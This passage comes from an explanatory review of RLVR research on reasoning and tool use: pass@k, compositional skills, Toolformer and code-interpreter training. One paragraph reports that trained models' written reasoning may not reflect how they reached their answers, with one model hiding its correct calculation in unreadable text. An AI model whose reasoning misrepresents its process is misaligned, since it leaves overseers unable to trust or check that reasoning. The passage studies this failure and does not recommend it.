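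The model attempted the single training problem 1,024 times at every training step, so it still received a lot of feedback. But its improvement spread to all the subjects in MATH-500, which fits much better with training eliciting abilities the model already had than with teaching it new ones.

### Lucky guesses and hidden gains

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k because it counts any right final answer. AIME competition answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Base models may benefit more from luck than trained models because their answers vary more and so cover more of the possible numbers.

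Yue and colleagues tested this objection by reading the reasoning. They took the GSM8K problems that the base model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts and read every attempt that reached the right answer. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one of these attempts had correct reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case. The starting models also caught up in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely, although those models were already instruction-tuned. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the main result, but these checks cover few problems, and the share of lucky answers is probably higher on the hardest ones.

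Pass@k can also underestimate what RLVR adds. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems and tracked its results on individual test problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. A larger number that the base model could solve became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

The losses come largely from training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is nearly 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it still makes the model's solutions more alike, and rare solutions to other problems can disappear. On two of the harder tests, the last 15 training passes raised average accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

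When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while standard RLVR lowered it to 46.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three. The base model may also be able to solve a problem it failed 256 times, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

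### Which tokens make the difference

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain from RLVR they could reproduce without changing the base model's weights. Their RLVR training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The main test combines the two models in one response. If both models assign the highest probability to the same next token, a program samples from the base model as usual. Otherwise, it takes the RLVR model's most probable token. The table compares the result with those of two weaker interventions.

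| Method | Accuracy | Share of the RLVR gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, response starts with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, plus the base model's own favourite wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| RLVR model's favourite wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RLVR model | 19.3% | 100% |

The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as many as the RLVR model's responses and nearly twice as many as the base model's. The RLVR model supplied only about 4% of those tokens, or about 250 per response, but each one affects everything the base model writes after it.

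The first token taken from the RLVR model was always "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with this word recovered 35% of the gain. Power sampling, which favours responses that are probable as a whole, recovered none of the gain. The later replacements contributed more than the opening word, mostly because of the specific tokens the RLVR model supplied. Using the base model's most probable token at the same positions gave less than a third of the extra improvement.

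These choices are hard to describe with a simple rule. The RLVR model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, which suggests the RLVR model had learned to stop and check. But when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In the successful responses they examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. RLVR may have made the model better at identifying when a check is needed, although they didn't test this directly.

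They also ran a larger test with hundreds of attempts per problem:

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the RLVR model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combined responses did better than both, so most of the gain in accuracy is possible without losing so much variety. However, only their lead over the RLVR model is statistically significant, not their lead over the base model. Combining the models also means running both at every token, so it is more a diagnostic tool than a practical method.

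These results show that the base model often made the wrong choice at important points in the text. Because the base model wrote 96% of that text, the results don't show that RLVR created new ways of reasoning.

### Why an opening goes further on easier problems

The 35% seems to conflict with the results for Olmo-3-7B, in which a two-token cue did as well as reinforcement learning, but the difference is mainly due to the problems tested. On MATH-500, the cue gave Olmo slightly more than the full gain from reinforcement learning. It gave 81% of the gain on the AMC, a harder competition, and 49% on AIME 2024.

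The opening of a solution can set the model on a careful approach, but it has little effect on what the model writes thousands of tokens later. If a model makes each important decision correctly 95% of the time, it gets through 5 decisions without a mistake 77% of the time, but through 30 only 21% of the time. Starting the right way may be most of what the model needs on a short problem, but RLVR has more to add on a long one, which also requires better decisions along the way.

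Other differences may contribute. Zhang and colleagues used a different model, took the opening from that model's RLVR version instead of searching for the best opening, and stopped responses at 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the limit in the Olmo tests. They tested the opening by itself only on AIME problems, so they have no figure for the same model on easier problems.

### Longer training and new combinations of skills

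Most of the evidence that RLVR can extend what a base model can solve comes from tasks on which that model does very badly. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is an early example. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that it extended what a model could solve on such tasks, including two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Longer training alone can't explain this, because Chen and colleagues' long runs on ordinary mathematics problems reduced the number of problems solved. The choice of tasks probably matters as much as the length of training.

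Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* in which they knew exactly which skills the model had. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn to "balloon" gives "balon" and then "nolab". They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function from its name alone. Then they used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, and tested the model on combinations of functions that it had not seen during reinforcement learning.

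After reinforcement learning on problems that combined only two functions, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both accuracies near zero. When the model was instead fine-tuned on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, its accuracy on three functions never exceeded 2.6%.

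On these harder problems, the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank as usual.

Before training on pairs of functions, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring part of the combination, for instance by applying only one function. The training eliminated this error, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

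If accessible support means what a model can produce within about a thousand samples, training enlarged it. The starting model didn't nest the functions it had just memorised, even in a thousand attempts. One could still argue that this was elicitation, because the starting model was instruction-tuned and its training data surely included a lot of code with nested functions.

The new skill also carried over to the number game Countdown. Training on combinations of string functions raised accuracy on three-number games from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the game's basic moves.

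These results all come from artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result with verifiable problems joined in pairs, where the model needs the answer to the first problem to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on the separate problems. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters also did better after training on pairs.

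### From 0% to 100% on one family of tasks

Sun and colleagues chose a task that their starting model could not do at all. They based it on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. They turned the game into a programming task with a new syntax and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions are very unlikely to be in the model's training data. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours.

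Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR made no progress, as expected when every attempt gets the same reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward alone soon stopped helping. Almost no program passed every test, but the training had brought the model close enough to produce an occasional full solution.

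Training then switched to the strict reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole family of problems.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can get a model to do something it practically never did before. But the starting model had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show what the same method would do with a base model. The partial credit also gave the model information that a simple right-or-wrong check lacks. In a related set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models did well on harder versions and on combinations of skills, but poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

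### What the model needs before training starts

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides have been studying models in different starting states. Qu describes a starting state by two quantities. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, which is close to the idea of accessible support. Primitive coverage is how reliably it can carry out each step separately. Together they give three situations:

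- Amplification: the model can do the steps and sometimes produces a full solution. RLVR makes success more frequent, mostly improving results with few attempts. Du, Tang and colleagues' 29 problems belong here, as do most of the mathematics problems Yue and colleagues used.
- Composition-limited: the model can do each step but rarely or never puts them together, as with Yuan and colleagues' string functions. RLVR can help if some complete solutions turn up during training. Otherwise the model first needs examples, easier problems or partial credit.
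- Acquisition-limited: the model lacks one or more of the steps. It first needs training that supplies them, such as mid-training or supervised fine-tuning.

The Manufactoria puzzles are harder to classify because nobody measured the model's performance on the separate steps. They were probably composition-limited, since the model could write programs that passed some of the tests.

Qu tested the framework on five-digit strings with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any tens. Starting from 58214, F gives 82145 and then G gives 12145. Each problem used two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on new problems before and after the reinforcement learning.

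| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
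| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After separate training on F and G, all three models could do both operations almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then improved Gemma but did not improve the two Qwen models. According to the training records, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts per problem before reinforcement learning. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start from.

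A starting success rate of 0.3% was also enough for a substantial gain. In the models that had learned F and then seen 300 combinations, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 as well as accuracy. Making very rare successes more common can therefore raise scores that allow many attempts, so an increase in such a score doesn't prove that a model has learned to do something it couldn't do at all before.

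These experiments are much stronger evidence for the importance of full-solution support than for that of primitive coverage. The models trained on F and 300 combinations almost always failed at G when tested on it alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions, so testing the steps separately missed a skill the models had. Qu accepts that measuring the steps separately has not yet been shown to improve on counting complete solutions. The models and tasks were also very small, and real mathematics problems rarely divide so neatly into steps.

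The framework still helps explain why two studies disagree about composition. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only single problems. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose model improved even though its supervised training had included no combinations. But they began reinforcement learning with pairs and discarded any problem on which all attempts failed, so their model must have been solving some pairs already. A model that has seen only single problems may never succeed if it starts with longer chains.

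*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning depends on a good start. With reinforcement learning alone, scores on chains of four string functions stayed below 3%. Supervised training on combinations raised scores on two versions of the task to about 40% and 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised them to about 50% and 61%.

Training a model on individual steps is also a poor substitute for training it on whole problems. *OMEGA* (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. The models did well on each skill but nearly always failed when a problem required both. However, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

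### Skills that post-training adds too late

Some skills may need so much training that adding them after pretraining makes little sense. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu describes an experiment with models pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions. These models had seen no examples of noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights failed to teach them this skill. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining had.

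This is an extreme case, because ordinary web text contains plenty of corrections. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.2-3B needed only 8.3 million tokens of text rich in checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning could build on these habits. Its original training data probably already contained examples of them, unlike that of Allen-Zhu's models. Allen-Zhu's experiment also used supervised training, but reinforcement learning would presumably do no better, because a model that never corrects an error produces no corrections to reward.

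Gaps of this kind can exist in models trained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of good web data, then gave them a simple puzzle. Each model was given three people's birth years and told that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. It then had to say when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The best models were right about 50% of the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

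Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple reasoning examples into pretraining from an early stage. All the tests used base models, so they don't show whether post-training would enable a model to solve the puzzle. Letting a model write out the connecting step might also help. But the results do show that a developer can't assume a model has a basic skill just because it scores well on standard tests.

### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

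A model's written reasoning can become reliable without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. RLVR rewards the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward accuracy in the text before it. When Yue and colleagues read the RLVR model's correct answers to problems it rarely solved, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 23 of 25 GSM8K problems, but for only 4 of 6 AIME problems. After more than 1,400 steps of training on the sail problem, Wang, Yang and colleagues' model surrounded the correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages, though its reasoning on other problems stayed readable. These checks measure whether the written steps are valid and legible, but a model could write valid steps after its answer was already determined. To test for this, researchers would have to change the reasoning, or plant a hint in the question, and see whether the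 answer and the explanation change together.

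## Using tools

In the reasoning experiments described so far, the model wrote every word after the problem. When a model uses a tool, such as a calculator, a search engine or a computer's command line, some of the text comes from outside the model. The model writes a request, known as a tool call. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model that works through a task in this way is often called an agent.

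To use tools, a model must know what a tool does, write a valid call, decide when a call is worth making, read the result, and carry on through many steps when some of them fail. A base model can learn much of the first two skills from code, documentation and command-line logs, and it gets some practice at reading results from error messages followed by fixes. It learns little from this text about when it needs help itself, or about how to finish a long task.

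### A correct call with an invented result

Suppose a prompt shows a base model two examples of a calculator, each with a call, an arrow and a result. It then asks for the price of 487 crates at £36.15 each. The model might continue:

Calculator(487 * 36.15) → 17,482.05

The model then gives a price of £17,482.05. The call is valid, but no calculator ran, and the correct price is £17,605.05. The model predicted a number after the arrow because both examples had one there, and it had no instruction to stop and wait for the calculator's result.

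The simplest fix is for the harness to stop sampling at the arrow, run the calculation, insert the true result and let the model continue. Post-training can also teach the model to end its turn after a call.

Base models write code even when they aren't offered a tool. Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python code in about 65% of its answers to MATH-500, and with no interpreter attached, it writes the program's output itself. This invented output is sometimes correct to many digits, so it is easy to miss that the code was never run.

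### Toolformer

An early method let a base model produce its own training examples. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, gave GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few examples of each tool and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict:

min(L_none, L_call) − L_result ≥ τ.

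Here L is the model's loss on the words that follow, with no call, with the call alone, or with the call and its result, and τ is a threshold. If a sentence says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, inserting a calculator call with the result 0.29 just before "29%" lowers the loss. An irrelevant result usually doesn't lower it, so the filter removes that call.

After fine-tuning on the surviving calls, the model's accuracy on three sets of arithmetic word problems rose from 7.5% to 40.4%, from 5.2% to 29.4%, and from 9.9% to 44.0%. With calls blocked, it scored 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0%, so most of the gain came from using the calculator.

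The base model could already write usable tool calls after seeing a few examples, so this part of the training was elicitation. Getting the model to make calls often enough was harder. When it always chose its most likely token, it made a call on only 8.5% of the questions in one factual test. Schick and colleagues therefore started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely, and the model then made calls on 100% of the questions. The method also allowed only one call per input and included no examples in which one call used the result of another.

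### What code supplies

A tool call looks much like a line of code, with a name followed by arguments in a fixed layout. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) compared two small Spanish-language security models with the same design and tokenizer. About 65% of the smaller model's training text was code and technical material, and only about 0.1% was instruction examples. The larger model was trained mostly on web text, then on about 6 billion tokens aimed at tool use.

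A keyword test scored the two models almost equally, at 0.660 and 0.650, because mentioning a tool in prose counted. When Santillana gave each model the start of examples from its own training data, the smaller one wrote a valid tool call in 6 of 6 cases and the larger one in none. The larger model assigned a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 to the token that opens a call. About three GPU-hours of better-designed fine-tuning raised its rate of valid calls on 269 training examples from 10.0% to 95.9%.

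This fits the idea that code makes the call format easy to bring out. But the models also differed in size and in the length and order of their training, and most results come from single runs, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

A base model is hard to test on the later steps because it rarely keeps to a long exchange. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by splitting records of successful work into single decisions. For example, the model sees the first few commands of a software installation and has to write the next one. The paper also reports that six models with nearly equal base scores on the MMLU exam differed, after post-training, by 30 points on a test of fixing software bugs. General knowledge is evidently a poor guide to agent skill, although differences in post-training may explain part of that gap.

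### Deciding when to call

A model that writes valid tool calls can still make them at the wrong time. Both of Santillana's models called tools far too often. On prompts that mentioned a security flaw or a shell command but didn't need a call, the smaller model made no call only 9% of the time, and the repaired larger model only 17%.

Much bigger post-trained models do this as well. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen3 and Llama models tasks ranging from simple sums to arithmetic with trillions. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without one, then trained a simple classifier to predict this from the model's hidden states just before it responded. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier scored the first higher 89–96%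 of the time.

The researchers used the classifier to prefill each response with a sentence saying whether the model needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Asking the models to reason about the choice first worked much less well, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described calls without making them. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also distinguishes between recognising that a tool is needed and calling it.

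This resembles abstention, where the model has a usable signal that its output doesn't fully reflect. But these experiments used post-trained models, so they don't show whether the signal comes from pretraining. Either way, developers have to decide how much a call should improve accuracy to be worth making.

### Reinforcement learning with a code interpreter

Several teams have applied RLVR to base models with access to Python, without first showing them examples of tool use. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math base models on 28,740 competition problems. Whenever the model wrote the marker for program output, the harness paused generation, ran the latest code, and inserted the real output or, if the code failed, the last line of the error message. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

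The 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 percentage points above a version trained without the interpreter. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps, and more of the code ran without errors. When an error message reported a wrong data type, the model rewrote its program and solved the problem. An extra penalty for code that failed to run did not help, perhaps because it encouraged overly simple programs.

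Qwen2.5-Math already had a strong habit of solving problems in code, so this looks largely like elicitation. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes a similar experiment with the general Qwen2.5-7B base model. The share of its responses that used code first fell, probably because its early programs were poor and earned little reward, then rose to 89%. The trained model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.7% for a model trained on the same problems without a tool. On the easier MATH-500, the tool gave no advantage (80.2% with it, 82.2% without). In over 90% of the correct answers that used code, the model ran it only once, so this training gave little practice at long exchanges.

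### Why long exchanges destabilise training

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained the same base model to use the interpreter over several turns. Its harness stopped the model after each complete block of code, so the model could not make up the output.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base, no tool | 3.2% | 51.9% |
| Base, with interpreter | 1.7% | 18.0% |
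| Ordinary RLVR over several turns | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| SimpleTIR | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Giving the untrained model an interpreter cut its MATH-500 score by about two-thirds, so real results alone were clearly not enough. Ordinary RLVR helped, but training was unstable, and the best AIME score was slightly below the 22.1% reported for training without a tool.

Xue and colleagues trace the instability to the inserted results. Program output often differs from the text the model would have predicted, which makes the model's next words less predictable. Those words become part of the next turn's prompt, so the problem grows. In one example, the text was normal in the first turn and nonsense by the fourth.

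Unlikely tokens can also cause huge updates. The usual limit on r, a token's new probability divided by its old one, doesn't cap large values of r when an attempt has a negative advantage. Suppose a token's probability was 0.001% when the model wrote it and is 0.1% after a small update, so r is 100. With an advantage of −1 and ε = 0.2, the formula takes the smaller of −100 and −1.2, which is −100. Training on an attempt with a bad final turn also lowers the probability of everything before that turn, including correct early steps, so the model learns to avoid long exchanges.

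The team solved this by discarding any attempt with a "void turn", which is a turn that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Filtering out individual tokens worked much less well, with AIME scores of 23.3% when filtering unlikely tokens and 26.3% when filtering tokens with a large r.

With stable training, the model learned to recover from errors without demonstrations. The 32-billion-parameter version fixed an error along the way in 38.0% of its correct answers, compared with 25.8% for ReTool, a model first trained on examples of tool use. ReTool still scored higher on AIME 2024 (67.0% against 59.9%), but it started from a model already specialised in mathematics. These exchanges had at most ten turns, far fewer than many software tasks need.

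### Mid-training on records of agents at work

To prepare models for longer tasks, developers increasingly add records of agents' work to mid-training data. Each record includes the task, the model's tool calls, the results and the model's next steps. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) argues for keeping this whole sequence together, because separate examples of finding a bug and editing a file don't show how one leads to the other.

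Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested the value of such records in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, mostly code repositories, proposed code changes and logs. One version of the mix also included agent records, at about 10% of the total. All the resulting models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on agent-focused data. The last column shows the average score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, across six harnesses.

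| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average over six harnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.7% | 22.9% | 48.1% |
| Without agent records | 60.5% | 18.5% | 49.9% |
| With agent records | 63.5% | 25.1% | 59.8% |

The records produced most of the gain, and they helped most outside the main harness. With the Codex harness, for example, the score rose from 42.1% to 61.1%. Since the bugs were the same, much of the gain must have been in the model's ability to work with unfamiliar instructions and call formats.

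Training on edit histories also helped the model keep track of its work. In a separate test, the model had to reconstruct files from their edit histories. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training, it got 29.8% of files exactly right if half the data consisted of edit histories, and 1.3% if none did.

Whether to train a model to predict tool results is less settled. Singhal and colleagues found that training the model to predict both tool results and its own actions lowered its SWE-bench score from 37.8% to 27.5%, in tests with an earlier fine-tuning recipe. They suspect that long, noisy outputs take capacity away from learning what to do. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes training on tool results so that the model learns how code and its environment behave. The models and data differ, so Singhal and colleagues' result may not apply everywhere.

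Each NVIDIA comparison is a single run, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The team also didn't test whether using the same number of tokens for longer fine-tuning would have worked as well.

### Which parts need teaching

A base model trained on plenty of code already has most of the knowledge and ability it needs to write calls to common tools. A few examples or a short description can bring these out, and the prompt can include documentation for a new tool. A model trained on little code may need fine-tuning even to learn the call format.

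Base models also seem to have most of the ability to read a single tool result, since reinforcement learning quickly improved it without demonstrations, but no study here isolates this skill. A direct test would give a base model a correct tool call and its true result, then check whether it uses the result properly.

Persistence over long tasks is the tool-use skill most likely to need teaching. Training examples for it often come from stronger models. *Let It Flow* (2025), for instance, describes about 300 billion tokens of records generated by models such as Claude. Such records can contain behaviour that the base model would almost never produce, so training on them could teach a new ability, but it could also make an existing one easier to bring out. The NVIDIA results don't show which happened. After 500 billion tokens of mid-training, the share of bugs the model fixed at least once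 in three attempts rose from 72.2% to 75.0%. Singhal and colleagues take this kind of gain as a sign that the model can solve more tasks, but three attempts are too few to rule out that the original model could already solve them occasionally.

The experiments with code interpreters have a similar gap. They compare average accuracy before and after training, but don't report how many problems the base model could solve in hundreds of attempts with the same tool. Giving it those attempts, with a good few-shot prompt and a harness that stops generation after every tool call, would show how much of the improvement the base model could already achieve.
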